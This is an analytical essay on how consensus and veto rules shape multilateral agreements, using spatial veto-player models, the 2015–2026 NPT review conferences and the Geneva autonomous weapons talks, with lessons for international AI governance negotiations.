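Political scientists have a simple way to work out which texts can survive a veto. Put all the possible texts on a line according to how much they demand, and call a text's strength x. The status quo, meaning what continues to apply if no text passes, sits at 0. Each party has an ideal strength t and prefers texts closer to it. The party will accept a text if it is at least as close to its ideal as the status quo is:

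|x − t| ≤ |t|

A party with a positive ideal t accepts any text from 0 to 2t. Suppose three parties have ideals of 1, 4 and 8. The first might want a sentence encouraging voluntary tests, the second a duty to report incidents, and the third a limit on capability.

| Party's ideal (t) | Texts it accepts (x) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 4 | 0 to 8 |
| 8 | 0 to 16 |
| −1 (joins later) | −2 to 0 |

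Under consensus, the first three parties can adopt only texts that all of them accept, which run from 0 to 2. The least ambitious party sets the upper limit, so it would still be 2 if the third party became ten times as ambitious. Under a two-thirds majority, the parties with ideals of 4 and 8 can outvote the first and adopt anything up to 8.

Within that range, the text depends largely on who drafts it. The least ambitious party would propose a text at 1. A chair who wanted the strongest possible text would propose 2, which would leave the least ambitious party no better off than if the talks had failed.

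Suppose a fourth party joins, with an ideal of −1. It wants a text that moves in the opposite direction, perhaps one under which governments would repeal their existing rules. The only point all four accept is 0, so nothing changes. A party happy with the status quo would have the same effect, because it would accept only 0.

Under two-thirds majority voting, the fourth party lowers the limit from 8 to 2 because a text now needs three votes, but the parties can still adopt one. If the fourth party abstains, the limit returns to 8 under the General Assembly's rules, which count only yes and no votes.

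The political scientist George Tsebelis developed this kind of analysis to compare national governments. He defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) argued that the potential for change falls as veto players become more numerous and their positions move further apart. He calls the set of outcomes that can defeat the status quo its "winset". In the example, the winset is empty because of the fourth party.

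However, the number of veto players can overstate how hard it is to reach agreement. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) showed that a player whose position lies between those of the others adds no further constraint. Tsebelis says the others "absorb" it. In the example, the parties with ideals of 1 and 8 absorb the one at 4, so giving it a veto or taking it away changes nothing. Adding twenty more states with ideals between 2 and 6 would not change the result either. A chair facing 128 delegations may have to satisfy only two or three of them, provided that the chair can find out which.

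The outcome depends as much on the status quo as on the parties. Suppose that an existing agreement is about to lapse, so failure now means −3 instead of 0. The party with an ideal of −1 will then accept anything from −3 to 1, because it prefers even a mildly unwelcome text to the lapse. All four parties can agree on a text at 1. A government that likes the status quo, however, has no reason to fear deadlock. On AI, governments that want each company to set its own pace are in this position.

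The model leaves out the embarrassment of being the one to object. Suppose that blocking a text is as bad for a government as moving the outcome one unit away from its ideal. With the status quo back at 0, the party with an ideal of 1 will accept texts as strong as 3, and the party at −1 will accept texts as strong as 1, so the four can again adopt a text. Embarrassment is probably why consensus bodies manage to produce texts at all, and why chairs hold back the final draft until refusing it would be most awkward. It does not deter a government that is proud to object, as Bolivia was.

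The single line is also a simplification because governments care about several issues at once. A package deal can win over an objector by giving it a concession on another issue.

### What happens with 128 states

Suppose each of the 128 parties to the weapons convention has a 98% chance of accepting a draft, and each decides independently. The chance that all of them accept is 0.98 to the power of 128, or about 7.5%. If each state has a 99% chance of accepting, the chance of consensus is still only about 28%. For an even chance of consensus, each state would need about a 99.5% chance of accepting.

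Under open signature, the draft that each state has a 98% chance of accepting would collect about 125 signatures on average. With the same text and the same states, a consensus rule would usually produce no declaration. The signed declaration would look like a major success, but it would achieve less if the three states that didn't sign were the ones that build frontier models.

States do not decide independently, so consensus is more likely than calculated. They talk to each other, follow the same allies and react to the same news. No state wants to object alone, so each acceptance makes the next one more likely. Chairs also revise a draft when they hear that a state plans to reject it. If all 128 states always made the same decision, the chance of agreement would be 98%.

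A few very reluctant states would lower the chance of consensus, which can never be higher than the chance that the most reluctant state accepts. If 127 states are certain to accept and the last has a 10% chance of accepting, the chance of consensus is 10%.

Blocs usually help because they reduce the number of separate decisions. If the 128 states form 16 blocs of eight, and each bloc decides as one with the same 98% chance of accepting, the chance of consensus rises from 7.5% to about 72%. The chair also has only 16 spokespeople to talk to.

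But that assumes the doubters in a bloc go along with the rest. If a bloc accepts a text only when all eight members like it, any one of them can turn the whole bloc against it, and the chance returns to 7.5%. A bloc can also make objecting easier, since a state backed by seven others avoids the embarrassment of objecting alone. Both kinds of bloc could appear at the nuclear treaty's review conferences, where much of the bargaining is between groups.

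Under open signature, if a hostile member persuades the other seven members of its bloc not to sign, the host loses eight signatures instead of one. Under consensus, the seven extra objections would make no difference because the first would already have blocked the text.

### Does a broader agreement have to be a shallower one?

If the least ambitious party sets the limit, an obvious answer is to leave that party out. This is the idea behind the breadth-depth trade-off, the claim that the more states an agreement includes, the less it can require of them. In the best-known statement of the trade-off, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued that organisations that start small and admit others later tend to end up cooperating more deeply than those that start large.

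Michael Gilligan, a political scientist, illustrates their reasoning with eleven states that pollute the same water, ranked from the one that wants to pollute least to the one that wants to pollute most. The states that join an agreement vote by simple majority on a single limit for all members, so the middle state among them gets the limit it prefers. If all eleven join, that is the sixth state. If only the five cleanest join, it is the third, so the limit is much stricter, but the other six states go on polluting as they please.

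Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replies that the trade-off depends on holding every state to the same limit. If two states have agreed to deep cuts in pollution and a third, more reluctant state asks to join, letting the first two pollute more would do nothing to attract it, because it wants a generous limit for itself and would rather its neighbours were clean. The agreement can instead give the third state a looser limit that still requires it to pollute less than it does now.

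He supports this with a bargaining model. Four states would each emit one unit of pollution if left alone, and a fifth would emit two. One of the four proposes a treaty that can set a different limit for each state. The table shows each state's emissions with and without the fifth state in the treaty.

| | Treaty with all five | Treaty without the fifth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposer | 0.51 | 0.47 |
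| Each of the three other clean states | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Fifth state | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Bringing in the reluctant fifth state makes the treaty broader and deeper. That state cuts its pollution by a third, and in return the three other clean states accept much tougher limits than they would without it. The proposer takes some of the gain for itself by polluting slightly more.

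Gilligan acknowledges an important limitation of this result. The fifth state would be better off outside the treaty, benefiting from its neighbours' cuts without making any. It joins only because the model requires every invited state to accept before the treaty can start, so refusing just prolongs the talks. Real treaties usually start without everyone, so although the model shows that reluctant members need not dilute an agreement, it doesn't show that they will join.

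History supports both sides. Gilligan notes that the founders of the GATT trade agreement invited states widely in 1947, including some very protectionist ones, and that when the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer came into force, its members accounted for 82% of world consumption of the chemicals it limited. Neither agreement required identical policies. But Bearce and Eldredge, in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, found that the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, became less effective at promoting trade among members as they gained more of them. A working-paper version of their paper suggests that this problem can emerge over time even if it is absent at first, and connects it with deciding by consensus. Their finding doesn't refute Gilligan, who is mainly concerned with what founding members can agree. It could also have another cause, such as later members having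 less to gain from trade.

The effect of adding signatories to an AI declaration depends largely on the clause. A text on testing could easily set stricter requirements for the few countries with frontier developers than for everyone else, so a hundred extra signatories need not weaken it. A ban on superintelligence is harder to vary by country, because a country with a looser limit could build what the others had agreed not to build.

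### The case for consensus

The strongest argument for consensus is that outvoting a powerful state achieves little. Gilligan points out that a legislative district that loses a vote on a national law still has to obey it, while a state that loses an international vote can refuse to sign. If a hundred small countries voted to cap the capability of American and Chinese models, developers in both countries would carry on as before. A consensus rule lets powerful states keep negotiating without the risk of being outvoted.

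Governments that support rules on autonomous weapons seem to think a majority vote is worth less than agreement from the states that make the weapons. They had a large majority in the General Assembly's First Committee, yet they still argued through the night in Geneva, where any state could block a text.

Delegates made a similar argument for UNCITRAL's use of consensus in its early years, when its members included both capitalist and communist states. They said consensus would make uniform trade rules generally acceptable, while a law passed by a small majority would do little to make the rules uniform. In a statement reprinted in the OSCE Yearbook (1999), the OSCE attributed its potential partly to decisions "based on transparency and consensus", but an organisation's praise for its own rules is weak evidence.

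States may also be more likely to keep promises they could have blocked. This is plausible but hard to test, because a text that everyone accepts may require so little that compliance takes no effort. In that case, good compliance would reflect the text's easy requirements rather than the decision rule.

The threat of a veto may improve a draft. Hirsch and Shotts, researchers at Caltech and Stanford, model what happens when people must put work into developing policies that others can block. Their model produces gridlock, but it also produces subtler effects, some of them good. For example, a drafter who badly wants to replace the status quo may work harder on a moderate proposal that sceptics will find difficult to refuse.

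Consensus can produce many texts. The General Assembly adopts more than 350 resolutions a year, about 80% of them by consensus, according to *The Importance of Consensus at the UN*, a paper by the campaign group C-Fam. The UN Office of Legal Affairs (2025) reported that the Assembly's legal committee adopted everything without a vote in 2024. But these bodies can vote if they have to, so a state that expects to lose a vote has good reason to accept a small concession and not object. The figures are therefore much weaker evidence about forums where one objection blocks a text.

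### The case against it

Critics call the typical consensus text the "lowest common denominator" of what its participants want, and in the spatial model that is almost literally true. UNCITRAL's note also records the worry that if consensus is the only method, any one participant can "hold the others to ransom". For example, a government might block a clause on incident reporting that it doesn't mind, to win a concession on chip exports. The note reports a sensible suggestion to make consensus the preferred method but not the only one.

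The best evidence for the critics comes from the European Union. For years, its governments made unanimity the norm in the Council of Ministers, even though the treaties permitted majority votes. The Single European Act, signed in the 1980s, introduced voting by qualified majority, which requires more than a simple majority. Tsebelis reports that hundreds of pieces of legislation followed and that the single market was complete within five years. He attributes this to the change from many veto players to a single collective veto player.

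The new voting rule only partly explains why those laws passed. The governments gave up their vetoes because they already wanted a single market, so they would probably have passed some of those laws anyway. The Council is also unusual in that a member state that loses a vote is still bound by the law, whereas a country outvoted on an AI declaration would not be bound by it.

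## Blocs at nuclear treaty review conferences

The parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) meet about every five years to review how states are carrying it out and to agree on further steps. Their rules have long allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but they have never used one to adopt a final document. In practice they work by consensus and do much of their bargaining through groups of states. They failed to agree on a text at the last three review conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026.

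### The treaty's bargain and its groups

The NPT came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. It recognises the US, Russia, China, France and the UK as nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. The other parties promise not to acquire one. In return, as NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) explains, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from the five to pursue disarmament. That commitment, in Article VI, has no deadline. India, Pakistan and Israel have nuclear weapons but never joined, and North Korea says it has left.

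*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states, though rivals, worked together to remove specific disarmament duties from the draft. At the same conference, the US accused China of a prohibited nuclear test, and China accused "one certain country" of exaggerating threats to justify spending trillions on its arsenal.

More than half of the treaty's parties belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries that includes Iran, Egypt and Indonesia. Its members argue that they gave up nuclear weapons unconditionally, so the five nuclear-weapon states can't put off disarmament until they feel safer. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Rauf (2026) finds this argument powerful. He has worked on the treaty since 1987, first as a Canadian delegate, and plainly sympathizes with the non-nuclear states.

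The New Agenda Coalition makes similar demands but has only six members: Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. It can agree on wording much faster than a movement of over a hundred states.

America's allies also call for disarmament, but they rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. Rauf estimates that the US keeps about 100 bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. NATO members oppose any text that questions this "nuclear sharing", which they say predates the treaty and is consistent with it.

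Some groups have members from more than one of these camps. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament campaign, lists twelve members of the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative: Australia, Canada, Chile, Germany, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Poland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. According to Rauf, three of them host American nuclear bombs. Mexico also belongs to the New Agenda Coalition.

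### How a bloc forms and keeps a position

At a preparatory session in 2024, Indonesia's delegate spoke for the non-aligned parties and cited the final document of the movement's latest summit, according to a United Nations record. Heads of state had already agreed on that wording, so a diplomat could repeat it but had little authority to give it up. To accept something weaker, the group's coordinator has to consult the members, and many of them have to ask their capitals. There isn't enough time to do this when a compromise is proposed on the last night.

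Chairs accept the delay because groups save them time. In 2024, the chair consulted each regional group separately so he could hear from as many states as possible on a tight schedule.

A bloc also holds on to a demand when it has already made a concession in return. In 1995 Arab states accepted the treaty's indefinite extension partly in return for a resolution on ridding the Middle East of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Nobody has carried out the resolution, so giving up on it would mean accepting that they had consented to the extension for nothing. At the 2026 conference, the Arab Group complained that the final draft reflected none of its core demands on the resolution.

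A bloc can offer a conference president little help on questions that divide its members. The Non-Aligned Movement nominated Iran as a vice-president of the 2026 conference, a largely ceremonial post. Gulf Arab states, which also belong to the movement, then exchanged sharp replies with Iran over the war in their region. The movement probably could not have agreed on a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme, even if the president had asked for one.

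Bridging groups try to find wording that members of opposed blocs can defend at home. The New Agenda Coalition did this in 2000, when it negotiated directly with the five nuclear-weapon states and got them to accept an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative has more modest aims. Its members could hardly agree on a text condemning nuclear sharing, but they can agree that nuclear-weapon states should be transparent and accountable, and they submitted a paper on this in 2024.

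The president of the 2026 conference took up an idea of this kind. His draft of 21 May gave each of the five a session at future review conferences for other states to question it about its national report. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, called this the most concrete element of the draft. A day later the president limited the sessions to a single review cycle, dropped the word "interactive" and moved them to a "private plenary". Bridging groups can get an idea into a draft, but they cannot make the five accept it.

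Proposals also fail when their sponsors don't consult other states first. The day before the 2026 conference ended, the Netherlands proposed a shorter review cycle on behalf of several EU members, Argentina, Australia and Canada, but it failed. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, was surprised that they proposed it at all, since basic soundings would have shown that it lacked support. Rauf suspected a ploy to reduce scrutiny of the nuclear-weapon states, a suspicion that even a reasonable proposal invites when it comes from one camp.

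### Seven conferences since 1995

| Year | Outcome | What decided it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | Parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote | A known majority, and a resolution on the Middle East |
| 2000 | Agreed final document with thirteen disarmament steps | The five's "unequivocal undertaking" |
| 2005 | No agreement on substance | Time lost on the agenda |
| 2010 | Agreed final document, the most recent one | A plan for a Middle East conference in 2012 |
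| 2015 | No agreed document | The Middle East zone |
| 2022 | No agreed document | Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant |
| 2026 | No agreed document | Wording on Iran |

The parties avoided a vote in 1995 because everyone knew indefinite extension would win. The treaty let a simple majority decide how long to extend it, and more than a hundred parties had co-sponsored a resolution to extend it indefinitely. Opponents could only bargain over the terms. The US, Russia and the UK sponsored the Middle East resolution, which Rauf calls an essential part of the package that persuaded the Arab states. But the same conference failed to agree on a review of how states had carried out the treaty, a question on which nobody could threaten a vote.

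The promises that made the 2000 conference a success caused a dispute in 2005. The US did not want the agenda to treat them as a standard for judging US conduct, while Egypt and others insisted on them. Delegations spent over half of their four weeks on the agenda and the programme of work. Johnson (2005), in *Spineless NPT Conference Papers Over Cracks and Ends with a Whimper*, reported that delegates from 153 countries went home without adopting any decision on how to advance non-proliferation or disarmament.

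Five years later, at the 2010 review conference, states did agree on a final document. According to Global Issues' *U.N. Nuke Meet Ends with Good Intentions and Empty Promises* (2010), John Burroughs of the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy saw one concrete achievement in it, the planned conference on a nuclear-weapon-free Middle East. Agreement had also depended on that issue. Godsberg's *NPT RevCon ends with a consensus Final Document* noted that states had weakened much of the action plan on disarmament. The Hudson Institute's *The 2010 NPT Review Conference Final Document* (2010) argued sceptically that reaching agreement is not a success in itself.

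The Middle East conference did not take place in 2012, and in 2015 the US blocked the final document over a new proposal to hold it. Provisions on the same issue had secured Arab states' consent in 1995 and 2010. In 2022 only Russia objected to the final document, because it referred to the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russian forces had seized.

### Four weeks in New York

The 2026 conference opened on 27 April, two months after American and Israeli airstrikes began a war with Iran. On the first day the US objected at length to Iran's nomination as vice-president. It cited Iran's record on safeguards, the inspections and accounting the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran had also kept inspectors out of the sites the US bombed in June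 2025, according to Associated Press' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Iran replied that two nuclear-armed states had illegally attacked facilities under inspection.

Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the UN, presided over the conference. He circulated a 13-page draft on 6 May, unusually early, to leave time for bargaining, and revised it on 13, 17 and 21 May. Delegates discussed one revision paragraph by paragraph. Australia said it could support the original wording of one paragraph but that a British alternative on moratoria would also be a good basis (United Nations transcript, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, less flexible delegations used the open sessions to restate demands they knew others would reject.

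Viet therefore made most of his progress by deleting text. The revision of 21 May cut the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45, and he issued an eight-page final draft around midnight, as the last day began. Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) quotes much of the first draft, and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares it with the final one.

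| Subject | First draft | Final draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iran | Concern about its safeguards record, and about attacks on its facilities | One bracketed paragraph saying Iran can never have nuclear weapons; nothing on the attacks on Iran |
| North Korea | Concern about its nuclear weapons programme | Nothing |
| New START, the US–Russian arms treaty that expired in February 2026 | Regret, and a call to negotiate a successor | Nothing |
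| Zaporizhzhia plant | The IAEA's safety principles | General wording on attacks against peaceful facilities |
| Nuclear sharing | Concern about possible new arrangements | Nothing |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | A call to maintain it | A general mention of emerging technologies |

The call for a New START successor was dropped in stages. By mid-May it had been weakened to a request that the US and Russia voluntarily keep to the old limits, and none of the nuclear-weapon states had objected to that. Viet still removed every reference to the treaty on 21 May. He was probably trying to keep US support, since the US had argued throughout the conference that such bilateral arrangements were outdated.

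The passages on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia remained in the text until the final night. Flatoff and Kimball say that Viet dropped them, apparently because Russia objected, and that their removal upset Japan, South Korea and several European states. Rauf says that only Russia had opposed language on AI and human control in nuclear command systems.

Wording on Iran was harder to agree because neither side would accept leaving the issue out. The draft of 13 May supported a "diplomatic solution" and replaced the reference to attacks on Iranian facilities with a general warning against attacking any peaceful facility. Iran disliked losing the reference and still objected to the mention of its own programme. The draft of 21 May dropped the support for a diplomatic solution and added that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the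 US insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. On the last day, the paragraph on Iran was the only one still in brackets.

When the plenary resumed at about five in the afternoon, Viet could put the text forward, with or without the Iran sentence, and make either Iran or the US object in front of everyone, or he could announce that there was no agreement. He announced that there was none, at China's suggestion, according to Rauf. "No one blocked consensus because I realized there was not consensus," he told reporters, adding that he had wanted to stay neutral.

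The US then tried to save the section on the review process by moving it into a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia rejected it. China said that the conference could not pick one part out of a package, and Viet concluded that there was no consensus on a separate decision either. The delegations had been working on the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", as quoted in Elbahtimy's *The Clock Ticks Down* (2026). This principle lets states make conditional concessions, but it also means that failure to agree on one paragraph blocks forty others.

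### Competing explanations

The American delegate said that his government had been ready to join the final draft and that Iran had held the other parties hostage. Republic World's *UN Chief Slams Collapse of Nuclear Non-Proliferation Talks* reported that Iran's mission to the UN blamed "excessive demands" by the US. The two governments more or less agree on what happened but disagree about which of them should have given way to remove the last visible obstacle.

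Russia's delegate complained that a large group of delegations had come to New York only to settle political scores, but this does not convincingly explain the outcome. European states spent much of the conference criticising Russia over Ukraine, but the talks failed even after Viet took out the passage on the Zaporizhzhia plant. Russia also praised the final text as a balanced compromise, understandably, given what Viet had removed.

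In June, Andrei Belousov, the head of the Russian delegation, said that Russia was not treating the failure as a tragedy, since the treaty remained in force and all its parties had agreed to continue the review process (RIA Novosti, 2026). As the veto model would suggest, deadlock does little harm to the nuclear-weapon states, since they keep their arsenals whether or not a conference reaches agreement.

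Others see causes beyond Iran. Rauf calls Iran the "proximate cause" but blames the five nuclear-weapon states, and the allies that rely on their weapons for protection, for stripping the text of substance. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) treats the Iran conflict as the primary cause, but says the conference might have failed for another reason without it.

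The quarrel over Iran stopped the agreement. The deletions that Rauf documents weakened the text, but they don't directly explain why it failed, because each one removed a reason for a powerful state to object. They may have contributed indirectly by leaving few states willing to fight for the draft. Elbahtimy, who followed the last day in New York, found widespread indifference to it even among the treaty's traditional supporters. Governments will press holdouts to compromise when they expect to lose something valuable, and this text gave them little to lose.

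Nobody can be sure who else would have objected. Viet said that more than one section had difficulties, and many delegations criticised the draft in their closing remarks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026). Those governments did not have to show whether they would have blocked the text, because Viet did not table it.

### Would it have helped to leave regional disputes out?

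Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue. He concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues, even if they can't ignore them. Chatham House likewise says that deadlock is almost certain when states ask a consensus body to take sides in an ongoing conflict. It cites 1985, when the US and the Soviet Union cooperated on an agreed text although arsenals were near their Cold War peak and Israel had destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq.

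The pattern is real, but it rests on only three cases, and the way presidents draft the text would produce it even if disarmament were the deeper problem. A president can usually soften a disarmament clause until the five nuclear-weapon states accept it, changing "urge" to "call on" or "negotiate" to "explore". A sentence blaming a particular country is much harder to soften, particularly during a war, so regional disputes are likely to be the ones still unresolved on the last night. The Ploughshares Monitor's *2022 NPT Review Conference fails to deliver* (2022) accepts that Russia alone blocked that year's text but says that deep rifts had ruled out even modest progress from the start.

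Leaving an issue out works only if the states that raised it will accept silence. It might have worked in 2022, when only Russia objected, although Ukraine's supporters might have rejected a text that ignored the plant. In 2026 Viet tried leaving out Ukraine and North Korea, and European and Asian states complained but did not publicly veto the text. He could not leave out Iran, because the US wanted the sentence about it as much as Iran wanted it removed. In 1995 and 2010, including the Middle East made agreement possible, because without it the conference presidents would have had little to offer the Arab states.

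If the US and Iran had both accepted silence in the text, disagreement over disarmament would probably not have prevented its adoption. The non-nuclear states had accepted diluted language in 2010, and in 2022 only Russia blocked a draft that many found weak. In 2026 the New Agenda Coalition said that many of these states had shown "considerable flexibility". They could have refused the text, but that would have blocked a document reaffirming the treaty they depend on.

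The five nuclear-weapon states would have been more likely to block a stronger text, though their threats were not always reliable. France said in May that it could not accept any reference to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but a factual mention stayed in the final draft. The US tried to remove support for the nuclear test ban, but a large majority of states kept it in. Viet might have been able to save more of the disarmament section, but it is impossible to tell how much because no state had to accept or reject the final draft.

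The 2005 conference is the best evidence that disputes over disarmament can make a review conference fail, because states fought there over whether earlier commitments still applied. The last preparatory session, in May 2025, was also a warning sign, and it came before the first American strikes on Iran. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* describes how states at the session failed to agree on recommendations or on strengthening the review process. But preparatory sessions usually end without recommendations, including the one before the successful 2010 conference.

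### Lessons for AI talks

Rivals that hold a technology can still act as a bloc when others ask them to limit it. The US, Russia and China attacked each other's nuclear policies for four weeks while removing the same kinds of obligations from the conference's draft text. American and Chinese negotiators could likewise remove a capability threshold from a draft AI declaration without coordinating, since both governments would probably dislike it.

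An AI text that required consensus would also be vulnerable to disputes over whom it names. If the US asked for a sentence blaming Chinese models for AI-based attacks, as Bessent has done, China would presumably respond as Iran did, perhaps by demanding a sentence about the attack on Hugging Face. A general clause on reporting serious incidents would avoid this, as long as neither side insisted on an example. Viet's experience suggests that a chair should settle this before governments publicly say they won't back down.

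A failed review conference leaves an existing treaty in force, so the stakes differ from those of AI talks. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded reporters after the 2026 conference that the parties' legal obligations remained in place. If governments fail to agree on limits to AI capability, they have no existing limits to fall back on. That ought to make supporters of restraint, though not its opponents, more willing to compromise.

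AI has no recognised classes of state. The NPT defines nuclear-weapon states by a cut-off date, so it is clear which five countries owe the others disarmament. An AI text would have to define its leading powers by something that changes, such as computing power or model performance, and companies rather than governments own most of the leading systems. The non-nuclear states can also say that they kept their side of a bargain by forgoing nuclear weapons in return for a promise of disarmament. A developing country that asks for computing power at an AI summit may have a good case, but it has made no comparable concession.

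## The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This is their longest consensus negotiation on anything related to AI, and states cannot settle disagreements by vote.

### The convention and its expert group

The CCW is meant to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework, and its five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. These cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and explosives left behind after fighting. The parties can add a protocol on a new kind of weapon without reopening the others, so the convention was an obvious place to take up autonomous weapons.

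Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, says that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The protocol on leftover explosives is more recent, but it mostly covers clearing them up. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks*, quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus there has turned from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible". Løvold is not neutral, since he works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but he gives the most detailed account of the 2026 conference.

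In 2013 the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the 2016 review conference then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, the group consists of state delegations, and any party can attend. It adopts its reports by consensus.

By 2019 the group had agreed eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies fully to these weapons and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Article 36 (2019), a British group that works on weapons law, pointed out that the 2019 version added only one paragraph to the 2018 list. France and Germany then presented the list under their Alliance for Multilateralism as "a political declaration", which gave the principles more prominence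 but added nothing to them.

The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, could have opened treaty negotiations. According to InfoCom, sources at the talks told Reuters that Russia, India and the United States were among the states that doubted the need for a treaty. The conference instead told the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 campaign groups, called this mandate ambiguous. "Possible measures" could indeed mean a treaty, a manual or very little.

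The group achieved little at its May 2023 session. *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (Moyes, 2023) describes how the group ejected observers at Russia's insistence. The session's main conclusion was that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. States were already prohibited from using any weapon unlawfully, so this committed them to nothing new.

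In November 2023 the parties gave the group three years to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" and to do so "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Supporters of a treaty could take "instrument" to mean a treaty, while opponents could point out that the mandate left the nature of the instrument open. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* describes the wording as "a carefully crafted formula". *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, called it a long-winded way of saying that the group would go on gathering ideas.

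### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised as delegations commented on it. By December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The definition still covers a weapon if somebody sets the target's parameters in advance.

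The draft takes what delegates call a two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The first tier prohibits the use of systems that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also prohibits using a system if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires.

All other systems fall into the second tier and need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In practice, commanders should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also make sure the system can't significantly change its own mission without a human, and that they can switch it off in time.

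A drone that circles for an hour and attacks anything with the heat signature of a tank would probably belong in the second tier. An army might lawfully send it over an empty stretch of front but not over a town, where it could mistake a bus for a tank. If the drone learned new kinds of target in flight, so that nobody could foresee what it would hit, using it would fall under the first tier's ban.

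The first tier adds less to existing law than it seems to, because that law already forbids weapons that nobody can use lawfully. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to go further and ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. A machine that reliably recognised enemy soldiers and attacked only them might satisfy the December draft, but the ICRC's proposal would ban it. Much of the argument about whether the world needs new law concerns cases like this.

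The group adopted its final report on the night of 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that Russia and the United States, among others, had insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The final version dropped references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The December draft had also required states to take its rules into account in the "design, development, and use" of these weapons, but the final version dropped the references to design and development and dealt mainly with use.

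Delegates disagreed about whether the report kept the two tiers. France said that it confirmed them, while Cuba complained that they were missing. Both had a point, because the report still had prohibitions and regulations but, as Brazil noted, no longer recognised the prohibition on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited.

### Where the states stand

Delegations explained their positions at a preparatory meeting a few days later. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* is an automatic transcript of the meeting, so some wording may be slightly wrong, but it is a better guide to their positions than anonymous briefings.

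The largest camp wanted negotiations on a binding instrument, and it grew fast in 2026. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted just over 40 states ready to negotiate on the rolling text at the start of the March session and over 70 at the end, after a group of African states joined them. By September Human Rights Watch put the number at 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, a majority. Austria argued that without common rules each country would interpret the law for itself. The ICRC's delegate told states in twelve different words that the group's old mandate was finished, out of worry that they would simply renew it.

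Russia said humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. It also claimed that these weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and it wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. It supported a new mandate for the group, provided it remained "a forum for discussions".

The United States delegate was warmer, praising the report and asking for several more years of talks, with more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. The delegate wanted the group to clarify how existing law applies but avoided saying whether the result should be binding. At the November conference, the United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

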